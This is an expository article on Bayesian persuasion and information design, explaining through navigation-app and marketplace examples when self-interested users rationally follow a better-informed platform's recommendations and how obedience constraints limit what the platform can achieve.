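# When self-interested users follow the recommendations of a better-informed platform

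## What do the platform and its users each know?

A recommendation platform gathers information from many people and uses it to advise each of them. Navigation apps are the standard example. Google Maps and Waze collect data from phones already on the road and use it to suggest routes to other drivers. A driver who is told to turn left can still go straight, and she will if she has reason to think going straight is quicker. With hotel rankings and product ratings, too, the platform knows more but the user makes the choice.

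Economists and computer scientists ask when a self-interested user has good reason to follow a platform's advice, and how much the platform can bring about by advice alone. The platform and the user often want different things. A driver wants to get to work quickly, while a platform may want the lowest total travel time for everybody, including people who will set out an hour from now. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, report a co-founder's admission that Waze sometimes recommends a route precisely because it has no information about it, then uses what it learns from the trip to help later drivers. Drivers who have heard of this practice may be more cautious about following Waze's directions.

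### A road over a hill

Suppose a driver can take the highway or a hill road, which is faster than the highway when clear and slower when icy. She cannot see the hill road from her house. Her *payoff* is a number for how good the outcome is for her, such as minutes saved. The *state* is the fact that affects her payoff but that she does not observe, which here is whether the hill road is clear or icy. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each state before any advice arrives. If she knows only that the road is clear on 30% of winter mornings, her prior for "clear" is 0.3.

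The app does know the state, and it chooses what to recommend by a rule, its *recommendation policy*, which may involve chance. Suppose it recommends the hill road on every clear morning and on three out of every seven icy mornings, picked at random, and the highway on the other icy mornings.

Now the app recommends the hill road. What should the driver believe? Out of 100 mornings, 30 are clear, and the app recommends the hill road on all of them. Another 70 are icy, and the app recommends it on 30 of those. So she hears this advice on 60 mornings, and on half of them the road is clear. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. It takes the prior of a state, multiplies it by the probability that the policy gives this advice in that state, and divides by the sum of the same products over all states:

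$$\Pr(\text{clear} \mid \text{advice: hill road}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

The result, 0.5, is her *posterior*, the probability she assigns to the state after receiving a message. When the app recommends the highway instead, her posterior for "clear" falls to 0, since the app never recommends it on a clear morning.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the same numbers in an example where a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and the judge starts from a 0.3 probability of guilt. They also prove that some policy can produce a given distribution of posteriors if and only if the posteriors average out to the prior (here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). An app therefore cannot make the hill road look better on average to a driver who knows its policy. It can only choose how to distribute the good and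 bad news over the mornings.

Real apps do not see ice directly either. They rely on reports from phones, which can mislead. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the analyst can handle this by defining the state as the most informative reading the platform can get and leaving out whatever lies behind it. *Recommending Paths* (Li, Courcoubetis and Duan, 2018) models the uncertainty explicitly. Its platform keeps a running probability that a road is in its bad condition, raising it when a driver meets a hazard there and lowering it when a driver gets through without trouble. The user then observes neither the road's condition nor the platform's running probability.

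### Fixing the rule first

The driver could do her calculation only because she took the three-in-seven figure as given. If the app looked at the road each morning and then decided what to tell her, she would have no reason to rely on that figure or on the 0.5. Most of the theory therefore assumes *commitment*, meaning that the platform fixes its policy before it learns the state and cannot depart from that policy afterwards.

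In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) assume that the designer commits to a rule before the state is determined. Users may then learn something privately, receive messages generated by the rule, and act on everything they have learned. This order distinguishes the subject from "cheap talk", in which an informed party chooses its words after seeing the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption of commitment is strong, but say it nearly holds when a school adopts a coarse grading scheme, an agency chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals, or researchers must register the design of a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Software that runs the same code on every request closely resembles the hospital scoring procedure, as long as the company doesn't change the code.

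### What kind of user

Users are often described as *myopic*, meaning that each cares only about the payoff of her present choice, not about what later users learn from it. In Kremer and colleagues' model, users are myopic because each chooses once and leaves, so she can't use anything her choice reveals.

A *sophisticated* user knows the model and the policy and can compute what a recommendation implies about the state. The driver on the hill road is sophisticated, since she worked out the 0.5. She is also myopic if she uses the result only to get to work sooner. Li and colleagues study users who are both myopic and "infinitely sophisticated" in analytical and computational ability.

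Real drivers don't reason this way, but the assumption is useful because a policy that works on such a user doesn't depend on deception. She understands the policy and still prefers to comply. The same policy may not work on ordinary people, who may distrust good advice for bad reasons.

### The model, the rule and the data

"The user knows how the platform works" can mean several things, and many confusions about this subject come from not distinguishing them. The user might know the *model*, which is the probabilities of the states and the payoffs in each state; the *rule*, which is the recommendation policy; or the *data*, which are what the platform has learned about the state today. A platform can share any of these with its users and withhold the others.

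| | On the hill road | Users in Li and colleagues' proposal | Users in Kremer and colleagues' model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Clear on 30 mornings in 100; minutes saved or lost | Known: how often the road changes condition, how likely a hazard is, what each trip costs | Known: the range of rewards each option may give, and how likely each reward is |
| Rule | Hill road on all clear mornings and three in seven icy ones | Known: the platform's algorithm | Known: the policy to which the platform has committed |
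| Data | Whether the road is clear this morning | Unknown: earlier drivers' reports and the platform's running probability | Unknown: what earlier users chose and what they got |

Suppose the driver knows the app's recommendation rule but has no prior for how often the hill road is clear. She still learns something from the advice, because the app is more likely to recommend the road when it is clear than when it is icy, by a ratio of seven to three. But without a prior, she cannot work out the probability that the road is clear. If it were clear on only one morning in 100, it would be icy on about 98 of every 100 mornings on which the app recommended it.

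Users can sometimes see a platform's data but not the rule it uses to rank options. Kremer and colleagues describe TripAdvisor, which let anyone read its individual reviews while keeping the formula behind its hotel ranking secret. A patient traveller could in principle have formed her own view from the reviews, but she could not have known why a particular hotel ranked fourth. Kremer and colleagues add that most users relied on the ranking and read only a few reviews because there were too many to read them all.

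Navigation apps also keep their rules private, and accounts of those rules differ. Li and colleagues describe Waze and Google Maps as suggesting whichever path currently has the lowest estimated cost. But by the co-founder's admission, Waze sometimes departs from this rule. To interpret Waze's advice, a driver would need to know which account is right and how often the exceptions occur. The theory makes the demanding assumption that users know the rule.

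Suppose the platform and the user both know the model. Li and colleagues write that such users "can reproduce the calculations of the platform". They are describing a platform that ignores all reports and recommends the road with the lower long-run average cost. The claim is literally true in that case because the calculation uses no data, so a user who knows the model and the platform's rule gets the same number.

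If the platform uses reports and keeps them private, a driver cannot rerun today's calculation, but she can run it for every input the platform might have. She weights each possibility by how often it occurs, discards those under which the rule would have given different advice, and averages over the rest. In the hill road example, there are only two possibilities. When the app recommends the hill road, she can rule out neither and ends at 0.5. When it recommends the highway, she can infer that the data are "icy". Li and colleagues' model has more possibilities. A driver sent to the riskier road infers that the running probability lies in the range where the policy chooses that road, and she averages over that range without learning the exact value. Reproducing the calculations in this wider sense means knowing the model and the rule and inferring as much as possible about the data.

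How much a user can infer from a recommendation also depends on what she knows about her place in line. Kremer and colleagues first assume that each user knows her exact place, and later that she knows only roughly when she arrives, such as before, during or after rush hour. The second person in line knows that the platform has seen at most one result, while the thousandth can suppose it has seen many, so the same advice under the same rule may leave them with different posteriors.

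Someone who had the model, the rule and the data would not need the recommendation, because she could produce it herself.

### What everyone knows that everyone knows

That procedure also requires an assumption about other drivers. Each driver weighs every possible set of data by how often it occurs, but the data are reports from other drivers. How often a given set occurs depends on whether earlier drivers followed the platform's advice, which depends in turn on what they knew and what they supposed about the drivers before them. Li and colleagues handle this by having each driver assume that all the others comply, and then checking that she wants to comply as well. Even if every driver knows the model and the rule, that alone doesn't make the assumption reasonable.

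The argument requires *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can behave differently when something is common knowledge than when each of them merely knows it. If a bridge closes and the city texts each driver separately, every driver knows about the closure, but each may still expect the others to head for the bridge and may avoid the streets around it. If the city instead announces the closure on a radio station that all the drivers listen to, and they all know that they all listen, no one expects a crowd there.

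Aumann (1976) gave this definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* and used it to prove a result about two people with the same prior. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors are equal, even if the two people started with different evidence.

The app and the driver hold different posteriors about the hill road, and neither is making a mistake. On an icy morning when the app recommends the hill road anyway, it gives "clear" a probability of 0 while she gives it 0.5. Aumann's result does not apply, because she does not know the app's posterior. If the app displayed its probability, under a rule that made the display truthful, a driver with no information of her own would adopt it. But Aumann's result concerns only beliefs, so the two could still have different aims. Even if they agree exactly on the probabilities and both think the hill road is probably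 slower today, the platform may still want someone to drive it and report back.

The shared prior is also an assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender and receiver of advice share a prior, and Bergemann and Morris assume that the designer and all the players do.

### Where the ideas come from

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, showed that players who receive private but correlated signals before a game can all do better than in any equilibrium without the signals. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a retrospective on that paper, describe the idea in its modern form, correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a plan at random and tells each player only her own part, and no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Forges and Ray note that Aumann's original framework allowed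 players to disagree about the probabilities, and that he did not focus on the case where they share a common prior until 1987.

Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, made obedience a general requirement for mediators who also collect private information from the people they advise. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, extended it to games with several stages. In both papers, the mediator learns about the world only from the players or during play. Kamenica and Gentzkow study a sender who controls what a single receiver learns. In the model of Kremer and colleagues, users arrive one after another, and each user's choice produces data for the next recommendation. Bergemann and Morris treat the mediator with many players and the sender with one receiver as special cases of information design, in which someone who can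 supply information but cannot force anyone to act chooses what to tell whom.

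## When is it rational to follow a recommendation?

The driver who heard "hill road" now assigns a probability of 0.5 to the road being clear. Whether she should take it depends on how many minutes she gains if it is clear and how many she loses if it is icy.

### A safe road and a risky road

A driver can take a safe road to work, which always takes 40 minutes, or a risky road, which takes 30 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed. The risky road is jammed on half of all mornings. Without advice, she expects it to take 45 minutes on average, so she takes the safe road every day.

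The platform knows each morning whether the risky road is clear. Under *full disclosure*, the platform tells users everything it knows about the state, so she would take the risky road on clear mornings and the safe road on the others. Her average would fall to 35 minutes.

Now suppose the platform wants more traffic on the risky road than that, perhaps because reports from there help later drivers. It recommends the risky road on every clear morning and also, with probability $q$, on a jammed one. Economists call this *pooling*: giving the same recommendation in good and bad cases so that the user cannot tell them apart. When she hears "risky road", her posterior for "clear" is

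$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5q}=\frac{1}{1+q}$$

and her expected time on that road is $(30+60q)/(1+q)$ minutes. This comes to 40 or less exactly when $q \le 0.5$. When she hears "safe road", she knows that the other road is jammed, and 40 minutes beats 60, so she always takes that advice.

| $q$ | Posterior for "clear" after "risky road" | Expected minutes if she obeys | What she does on hearing it | Share of mornings on the risky road | Average minutes, all mornings |
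| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | Obeys | 50% | 35 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 36 | Obeys | 62.5% | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40 | Indifferent; obeys | 75% | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 42.9 | Takes the safe road | 0% | 40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45 | Takes the safe road | 0% | 40 |

At $q = 0.5$, her posterior that the road is clear is two thirds. Out of 100 mornings, she hears "risky road" on 75. On 50 of these the road is clear and she saves 10 minutes; on the other 25 she sits in a jam and loses 20. The savings and losses are both 500 minutes, so she still averages 40 minutes, as she did before she installed the app, and neither gains nor loses by obeying.

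Beyond the limit, compliance stops all at once. At $q = 0.51$, the driver does best to ignore "risky road" every time she hears it, even on clear mornings, because she can't tell which mornings are clear.

At the limit, the result depends on how she breaks a tie. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent user does what the sender prefers. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021), a textbook chapter on recommendation systems, assumes the opposite, so the platform can get as close as it likes to the limit but never reach it. The difference matters little in practice, since with $q = 0.49$ she saves about eight seconds on average each time she obeys "risky road".

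### The condition in general

The same reasoning works for any number of states and actions. Write $\mu(s)$ for the prior probability of state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy recommends action $a$ in that state, and $u(a,s)$ for the user's payoff. After she hears "$a$", Bayes' rule gives her the posterior

$$\Pr(s \mid a)=\frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\pi(a\mid s')}$$

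She is willing to follow the advice if, under this posterior, $a$ has at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative $b$:

$$\sum_s \Pr(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s \Pr(s\mid a)\,u(b,s)$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the overall probability of hearing "$a$". It is the same on both sides, since, as Bergemann and Morris point out, her belief after the advice is the same whether she goes on to obey it or not. Multiplying through by it and collecting terms gives the *obedience constraint*:

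$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\bigl[u(a,s)-u(b,s)\bigr]\;\ge\;0 \quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } b$$

A policy that satisfies all of these constraints is *incentive-compatible*. If the platform never recommends $a$, the constraint for $a$ is $0 \ge 0$, which always holds.

In the road example, with payoffs in minutes saved, the constraint for "risky road" against the safe road is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,q \times (-20) \ge 0$, or $5 - 10q \ge 0$. For any problem with two states and two actions where the user would refuse without advice, the limit on $q$ is

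$$q \le \frac{\Pr(\text{good}) \times \text{gain in the good state}}{\Pr(\text{bad}) \times \text{loss in the bad state}}$$

This formula gives 0.3/0.7, or three in seven, for the hill road if the driver saves as many minutes on a clear morning as she loses on an icy one. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, apply the same formula to a bank depositor. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Staying earns the depositor $y$ if the bank is solvent and costs 1 if it is insolvent, with $y$ below 1. If the bank is insolvent, a regulator who wants to prevent withdrawals can persuade the depositor to stay with probability at most $y$.

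The constraint must hold against every alternative, so a policy that used to work can fail when a new option appears. Suppose a train opens that always takes 38 minutes. The driver now compares the risky road with the train, so the limit on $q$ falls from 0.5 to 4/11, or about 0.36. Drivers should also no longer follow a recommendation to take the safe road.

A lone user can't end up worse off on average by following an incentive-compatible policy than by having no advice. Let $b$ be the action she would choose without advice. Adding up the constraints against $b$ for all the recommendations shows that her average payoff from obeying is at least her average payoff from always choosing $b$. The platform can still keep her from gaining anything from its information, as it does at $q = 0.5$.

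An outside observer can use this constraint to check whether any messages could justify drivers' choices, even if she doesn't know what messages they receive. She needs to know the travel times, the prior, and how often drivers take each road on clear and on jammed mornings. If drivers reasoned correctly, the share of risky-road trips made on clear mornings equals the average probability they gave to a clear road when they chose it. If that share is 60%, those trips averaged 42 minutes, and no system of messages could have made them the best choice. Caplin and Martin introduced this check in 2015, and Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, uses it as half of a test for whether an unseen sender is steering people's choices. The other half checks whether the choices are consistent with a sender who strictly gains by persuading them.

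### Finding the best policy

In the obedience constraint, the prior and the payoffs are fixed, so the only unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. The constraint is linear because each unknown is multiplied only by a constant. It was not linear when the unknowns appeared in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

The platform's average payoff is also linear. If $v(a,s)$ is the platform's payoff when the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, its average is the sum of $\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,v(a,s)$ over all states and actions. The platform therefore maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with the probabilities in each state non-negative and adding up to one. This is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve. Its solution is the *constrained optimum*, the best outcome for the platform among incentive-compatible policies.

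With two roads, the program can be drawn in two dimensions. Let $p$ be the probability that the platform recommends the risky road when it is clear, which was 1 until now, and let $q$ still be the probability that it does so when the road is jammed. Each policy is then a point $(p, q)$ in a square. Users follow a "risky road" recommendation only if $q \le p/2$. They follow a "safe road" recommendation only if $q \le (1+p)/2$, which follows from the first condition. The policies that satisfy both conditions form a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$.

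A linear function on a triangle reaches its highest value at a corner. So whatever the platform wants, one of three policies is optimal: always say "safe road", which reveals nothing; disclose fully; or pool up to the limit. A platform that shares the driver's aims picks full disclosure. If the platform instead likes having drivers on the risky road on clear mornings and gains even slightly, on balance, from sending one there on a jammed morning, it will raise $q$ all the way to 0.5, since a halfway policy with $q = 0.25$ is always worse for it than one of the two extremes.

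The triangle doesn't depend on the platform's aims, so Bergemann and Morris solve such problems in two steps. They first find every outcome that obedient users could produce, then determine which of them the designer prefers. Their main example, in which a government wants a firm to invest, has the same three corners.

### Why recommendations are enough

Real apps show colours, warnings and arrival times, while the program above allows only one message per road. This restriction doesn't limit the outcomes the platform can achieve, because it can use plain recommendations that users obey to bring about any outcome possible with any system of messages. This is a form of the *revelation principle*.

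Suppose the app marks the risky road in colours. On clear mornings it shows green 60% of the time and yellow 40%, and on jammed mornings it shows yellow 10% of the time and red otherwise. Green means the road is certainly clear. After yellow, the posterior probability that the road is clear is 0.8, and the expected time on it is 36 minutes. The driver therefore takes the risky road on green or yellow and the safe road on red.

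Suppose the app draws a colour as before, but tells the driver only which road she would have chosen on seeing it. When she hears "risky road", she knows that the hidden colour is green or yellow, but not which. The risky road was the better choice after either colour, so it is better on any weighted average of the two. Her expected time on it is 32.7 minutes, and she follows the recommendation. Each colour still leads her to the same road, with the same probabilities, so the platform and the driver both get what they got when she saw the colours.

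The general proof follows the same steps. Given any policy and any set of messages, the platform can replace each message with a recommendation of the action the user would take after receiving it. Everyone who hears "$a$" would have received some message after which the expected advantage of $a$ over $b$ was zero or more, so the average of these advantages is also zero or more. This average is the left side of the obedience constraint, up to a positive factor. Slivkins proves the claim this way, including for users who arrive one after another.

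Adding detail to a recommendation can make people stop following it. Suppose that under the pooling policy at $q = 0.5$, the app adds "and it is definitely clear" on half of the clear mornings. When the driver hears only "risky road", the morning is now equally likely to be clear or jammed, so she expects the risky road to take 45 minutes and takes the safe road. Every extra detail splits one obedience constraint into several, and each has to hold separately. For the same reason, a designer never gains from giving people more information than they use to choose, as Bergemann and Morris note.

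With one user, the sender never needs more messages than there are actions or states, whichever is fewer, according to Kamenica's (2019) survey, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. An app that advises on ten roads but faces only two possible traffic conditions therefore needs at most two messages.

The argument assumes that the user computes posteriors. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) study pairs of computer programs that learn by trial and error, where one sends messages and the other, the receiver, acts on them. They argue that when each message names an action, a receiver that is still learning can only obey completely or ignore the messages, and that some bad advice early on pushes it towards ignoring them. For that reason, they drop the restriction to one message per action. A person who judges an app by last week's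 trips, without computing a posterior, may be closer to their receiver than to the sophisticated driver.

### Choosing beliefs instead of advice

Kamenica and Gentzkow start from beliefs. Because the driver's action depends only on her posterior, the platform can first choose her possible posteriors, as long as they average to the prior, and then work out a policy that produces them.

The probability that a user takes the risky road is 0 when her posterior for "clear" is below two thirds and 1 otherwise. Her prior is 0.5, so a platform that wants trips on the risky road gets none if it makes no recommendation.

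Advice splits the prior into several posteriors. Suppose the platform aims for posteriors of 0 and 2/3. They must average to the prior of 0.5, so they occur with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and the platform gets a trip on three mornings out of four. On the graph, this frequency of 3/4 is the height at 0.5 of the straight line from (0, 0) to (2/3, 1).

Every policy amounts to a weighted average of points on the graph, so no policy can do better than the lowest concave curve on or above the graph. (A concave curve never dips below a straight line between two of its own points.) Finding this lowest curve is called *concavification*, and its height at the prior is the sender's best possible value. In the example, the curve rises in a straight line to 1 at a posterior of two thirds and then stays flat. We can recover the policy by multiplying the posterior for "jammed" after "risky road" by the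 overall probability of that advice, then dividing by the prior for "jammed". This gives $(1/3 \times 3/4) / (1/2) = 1/2$, the same limit on $q$ as before.

For a platform that cares only about the driver's time, the graph shows the minutes she saves compared with the safe road. It stays at 0 up to a posterior of two thirds, then climbs to 10 at a posterior of 1. The lowest concave curve above it is the straight line between its two ends, whose height at the prior is 5. The best posteriors are therefore 0 and 1, which is full disclosure, and she averages 35 minutes. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal whenever the sender's graph is convex (bends upward), and that saying nothing is optimal when it is concave.

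They also prove that two features of the pooling policy are general. When the driver does what the platform likes least, she is certain that she is right to do so: she takes the safe road only when she knows the other is jammed. If the platform ever said "safe road" on a clear morning, it could switch that message to "risky road", gain a trip and make the advice more trustworthy at the same time. When she does take the risky road, she is exactly indifferent, since a platform that left her any slack could send her into a few more jams. (This second feature requires a mild condition that rules out coincidences in the sender's payoffs.)

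Kamenica traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968. They studied whether American negotiators might reveal facts about the country's arsenal by the way they bargained. Their mathematics remained part of the theory of repeated games for decades before anyone used it to design what information people receive.

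A graph like this works for two or three states. For larger problems a linear program is usually better, though it can become enormous. With 20 roads, each clear or jammed independently of the rest, there are more than a million states. Dughmi and Xu studied how hard the computation is in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015). According to Kamenica's summary, there is a fast method when the actions are statistically alike, and a fast approximate one when users will accept a small loss from obeying. In general, though, finding the sender's best value is at least as hard as counting all the travelling salesman routes under a given length through a set of cities. Accepting a small loss also makes a difference in the road example, where a driver who doesn't mind losing a minute on average would accept $q$ up to about 0.58.

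The linear program and the graph describe the same problem. Every linear program has a companion problem, its *dual*, whose solution is a set of prices. In the road example, each kind of morning has a price, measured in trips on the risky road. One more clear morning is worth 1.5 trips to the platform, because it adds one trip directly and another half trip by letting the platform send drivers into the jam more often. An extra jammed morning is worth nothing, because the platform already has more of those than it can use. The price of 1.5 is also the slope of the concave curve at the prior. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) proves the general version, in which the prices define a flat surface that touches the concave curve at the prior and never passes below it.

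### Many users at once

When a platform advises many people, a recommendation to one of them also carries news about what the others are hearing. Each user has to weigh both the state and the likely actions of everybody else, and she may have some information of her own, $t_i$. The policy now turns the state and everyone's information into a list of recommendations, one per user, and each user sees only her own. Write $\tau(t \mid s)$ for the probability that users hold information $t$ in state $s$, and $a_{-i}$ and $t_{-i}$ for the actions and information of everyone except user $i$. For each user $i$, each $t_i$, and each pair of actions $a_i$ and $b_i$, the obedience constraint becomes

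$$\sum_{s,\,t_{-i},\,a_{-i}} \mu(s)\,\tau(t\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid t,s)\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},s)-u_i(b_i,a_{-i},s)\bigr]\;\ge\;0$$

Bergemann and Morris call a policy that satisfies all these constraints a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. The definition reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium when there is only one possible state, and to the constraint in the two-road example when there is a single user with no information of her own. The inequalities are still linear, so a linear program finds the best policy.

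The concept also applies when there is no platform. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) shows that these equilibria are all the outcomes that could arise if the players know at least what they are assumed to know. An analyst who doesn't know what drivers hear from the radio or their friends can still rule out every outcome outside this set.

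Bergemann and Morris illustrate the effect of other users with two firms deciding whether to invest. Suppose, as on the risky road, that the good and bad states are equally likely, and that a firm that invests gains 0.5 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. If there is only one firm, a government that wants investment can recommend it in half of the bad cases and the firm will still follow. Now suppose there are two firms, and each gets a bonus of 0.1 if both invest. The government can then recommend investment in two thirds of the bad cases, provided that it gives both firms the same advice, so that a firm investing in the bad state also gets the bonus. When users get in each other's way, as drivers do, the bonus becomes a penalty and the best advice changes.

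Obedience is a weaker guarantee here than it was for the lone driver. Each firm is willing to follow the advice if it expects the other to follow it. If it expects the other to ignore the advice, it also expects to lose the bonus, and investing when the government recommends it would cost more than it gains. There is therefore also an equilibrium in which both firms ignore the advice. Bergemann and Morris assume that the designer can choose which equilibrium people play. Without that assumption, the revelation principle no longer holds for groups, and a designer who fears the worst equilibrium may need messages other than recommendations.

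## Why can the socially best recommendation not simply be issued?

Suppose each trip on the risky road saves later drivers 25 minutes in total, because the platform learns from it and gives them better directions. The safe road still takes 40 minutes. The risky road is equally likely to be clear, when it takes 30 minutes, or jammed, when it takes 60. The net social travel time of a trip is the driver's own time minus the time her trip saves others.

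On a clear morning the risky road has a net cost of 30 − 25 = 5 minutes, and on a jammed morning 60 − 25 = 35. Both are below 40, so if users did whatever they were told, a planner would send the driver down the risky road every day, at an average cost of 20. This outcome is called the *first best*.

If the app recommends the risky road every morning (pooling at $q = 1$), the driver learns nothing about the road from the recommendation, so she takes the safe one. The platform then learns nothing about the risky road, so later drivers save nothing.

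| What the platform does | Mornings on the risky road | Driver's own minutes | Minutes saved for later drivers | Net social cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First best, if drivers obeyed | 100% | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| The same advice, given to drivers who can refuse | 0% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Full disclosure | 50% | 35 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Constrained optimum ($q = 0.5$) | 75% | 40 | 18.75 | 21.25 |

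The constrained optimum, pooling up to the limit, is 1.25 minutes slower than the first best. Issuing the first best as advice is 20 minutes slower, which is as bad as having no app. A planner who chooses the best policy assuming everyone will comply can therefore do much worse than one who just tells drivers what the platform knows.

Pooling up to the limit is also risky. As $q$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the social cost falls slowly, from 22.5 to 21.25, but just past 0.5 it jumps to 40. If drivers think the road is clear on only 45% of mornings, their limit is about 0.41, and they will ignore a policy with $q = 0.5$. Full disclosure avoids this problem because a driver who knows the road is clear doesn't rely on her prior. If the platform thinks the chance that drivers will ignore the pooling policy is greater than 1 in 15, full disclosure has the lower expected cost.

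Honesty came close to the constrained optimum here, but it can fall far short. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou, in *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, simulate customers who arrive one by one and choose between two providers of unknown quality. They measure each policy's gain from shared experience as a percentage of the first-best gain. Over twelve starting situations, full disclosure captured between 6% and 88%, while a fairly simple incentive-compatible policy captured between 84% and 100%. Full disclosure did worst when one provider had the equivalent of 18 good reviews and 9 bad ones and the other had one of each. Customers who could see this rarely tried the provider with fewer reviews.

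### Why better wording does not help

The app can't get drivers onto the risky road every morning by using a cleverer set of messages. If it could, then by the revelation principle it could do the same with plain recommendations. The only recommendation that would produce this outcome is "risky road" every day, which drivers ignore.

Messages can't change what the driver expects on average. To take the risky road every morning, she would have to expect a trip of 40 minutes or less after every message, but the road takes 45 minutes on average.

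The app could also tell her how much her trip helps other people, but a myopic driver doesn't care. She would go if she valued other people's minutes at a fifth of her own or more, because the 25 minutes they gain would then make up for the 5 she expects to lose. That would change her payoffs, though, and the platform can't count on it.

### When the first best works as advice

The first best survives whenever it happens to satisfy the obedience constraints. In the road example, this can come about in two ways.

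If the risky road is clear on at least two thirds of mornings, it takes 40 minutes or less on average. Drivers are then willing to take it every day, with or without an app.

If a trip on the risky road saves later drivers less than 20 minutes, a trip into a jam has a net cost above 40 minutes. The planner then wants the driver on that road only on clear mornings, and so does she. The first best is therefore full disclosure, and she follows the recommendations. Once the saving exceeds 20 minutes, the planner wants her to drive into every jam.

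Conflicts like this have three common sources:

- **Learning:** the person who tries an uncertain option bears the cost while later users get most of the benefit, a problem that also affects the choice of a doctor or hospital, as discussed in *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024).
- **Crowding:** each user ignores the delay she causes others, and for this reason, as Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012), in *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control*, point out, self-interested users usually overuse a shared resource.
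- **Profit:** the platform may earn more from one choice than from another, for instance when sellers pay it for recommendations.

### What obedience costs a platform that sells recommendations

A profit-seeking platform has a different aim but faces the same constraint. In *Optimal Recommender System Design*, Lee (2021) considers a shopper looking for bug spray on Amazon, where there are two products and one sponsored spot. Amazon knows whether each product suits her, but she doesn't. Each seller alone knows its profit on a sale.

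For example, suppose each product suits her with probability 40%, and she gains as much from one that suits her as she loses from one that doesn't, so without advice she buys neither. Suppose also that each seller's profit per sale is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10.

If Amazon could make a shopper buy whatever it recommended, it would do best with an ordinary auction. The highest bidder would get the spot and pay the second-highest bid, or a minimum of $5 if that is higher, which would bring in about $4.17 per shopper on average. But the winner is the seller with the larger profit margin, and margin is unrelated to whether the product suits her. The sponsored product still has a 40% chance of suiting her, so she ignores it. Sellers then have no reason to bid, and the auction raises nothing.

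Lee's solution is to give a discount to sellers whose product suits the shopper and charge the others extra. With these numbers, Amazon should rank the sellers as if a good match added about 79 cents to the profit on a sale and a bad match subtracted the same amount. A sponsored product then suits the shopper half the time, which is just enough for her to buy it. Amazon earns about $4.05 per shopper, 12 cents less than if it could make her buy whatever it recommended.

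The general rule starts from each seller's *virtual willingness to pay*. This is the revenue the platform can expect from recommending that seller, after allowing for the profit it has to leave sellers so that they bid truthfully. The platform subtracts what Lee calls the "cost of persuasion" and recommends the product with the highest result, or none if every result is negative. For a shopper who is reluctant to buy, the cost of persuasion for product $i$ is

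$$\lambda\,(v_0 - v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is what the product is worth to her, $v_0$ is what she gets by buying nothing, and $\lambda$ is the *shadow price* of the obedience constraint, meaning the extra revenue the platform would earn for each unit of slack in it. A bad match counts against a seller. A good match has a negative cost, so it works as a bonus.

Sometimes $\lambda$ is zero. If good matches also earn sellers more, perhaps because fewer customers return the product, a platform that ranks by revenue already favours good matches. A shopper who was nearly undecided will follow such recommendations as they are. A shopper who is very keen to buy poses a different problem, because the platform must get her to accept "buy neither" when both sellers bid too little.

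In *Optimal Recommendation Mechanisms*, a newer version of this work, Lee (2026) also examines what shoppers gain from recommendations. Shoppers whose reluctance makes the constraint bind end up no better off than with no recommendations, like the driver at $q = 0.5$. All the others gain, even though the platform maximises its own revenue.

### Paying users to follow the advice

A platform with money to spend can loosen the obedience constraint. Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*, let the platform attach a payment to each recommendation, which the user receives only if she follows it. They show that large enough payments make any recommendation policy obedient. The payment for action $a$ has to cover what the user expects to lose by not taking her best alternative:

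$$p(a)\;\ge\;\max_{b\neq a}\;\sum_s \Pr(s\mid a)\,\bigl[u(b,s)-u(a,s)\bigr]$$

In the road example, the first best becomes obedient if the platform pays the driver the equivalent of 5 minutes for each trip. This lowers the social cost by only 1.25 minutes compared with the constrained optimum, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how the planner counts the money. If the payment is just a transfer from one person to another, it adds nothing to the social cost, and the 1.25 minutes are a net gain. If the planner counts each minute's worth of money as a minute of social cost, the payment adds 5 minutes to save 1.25, and the platform should stick to pooling.

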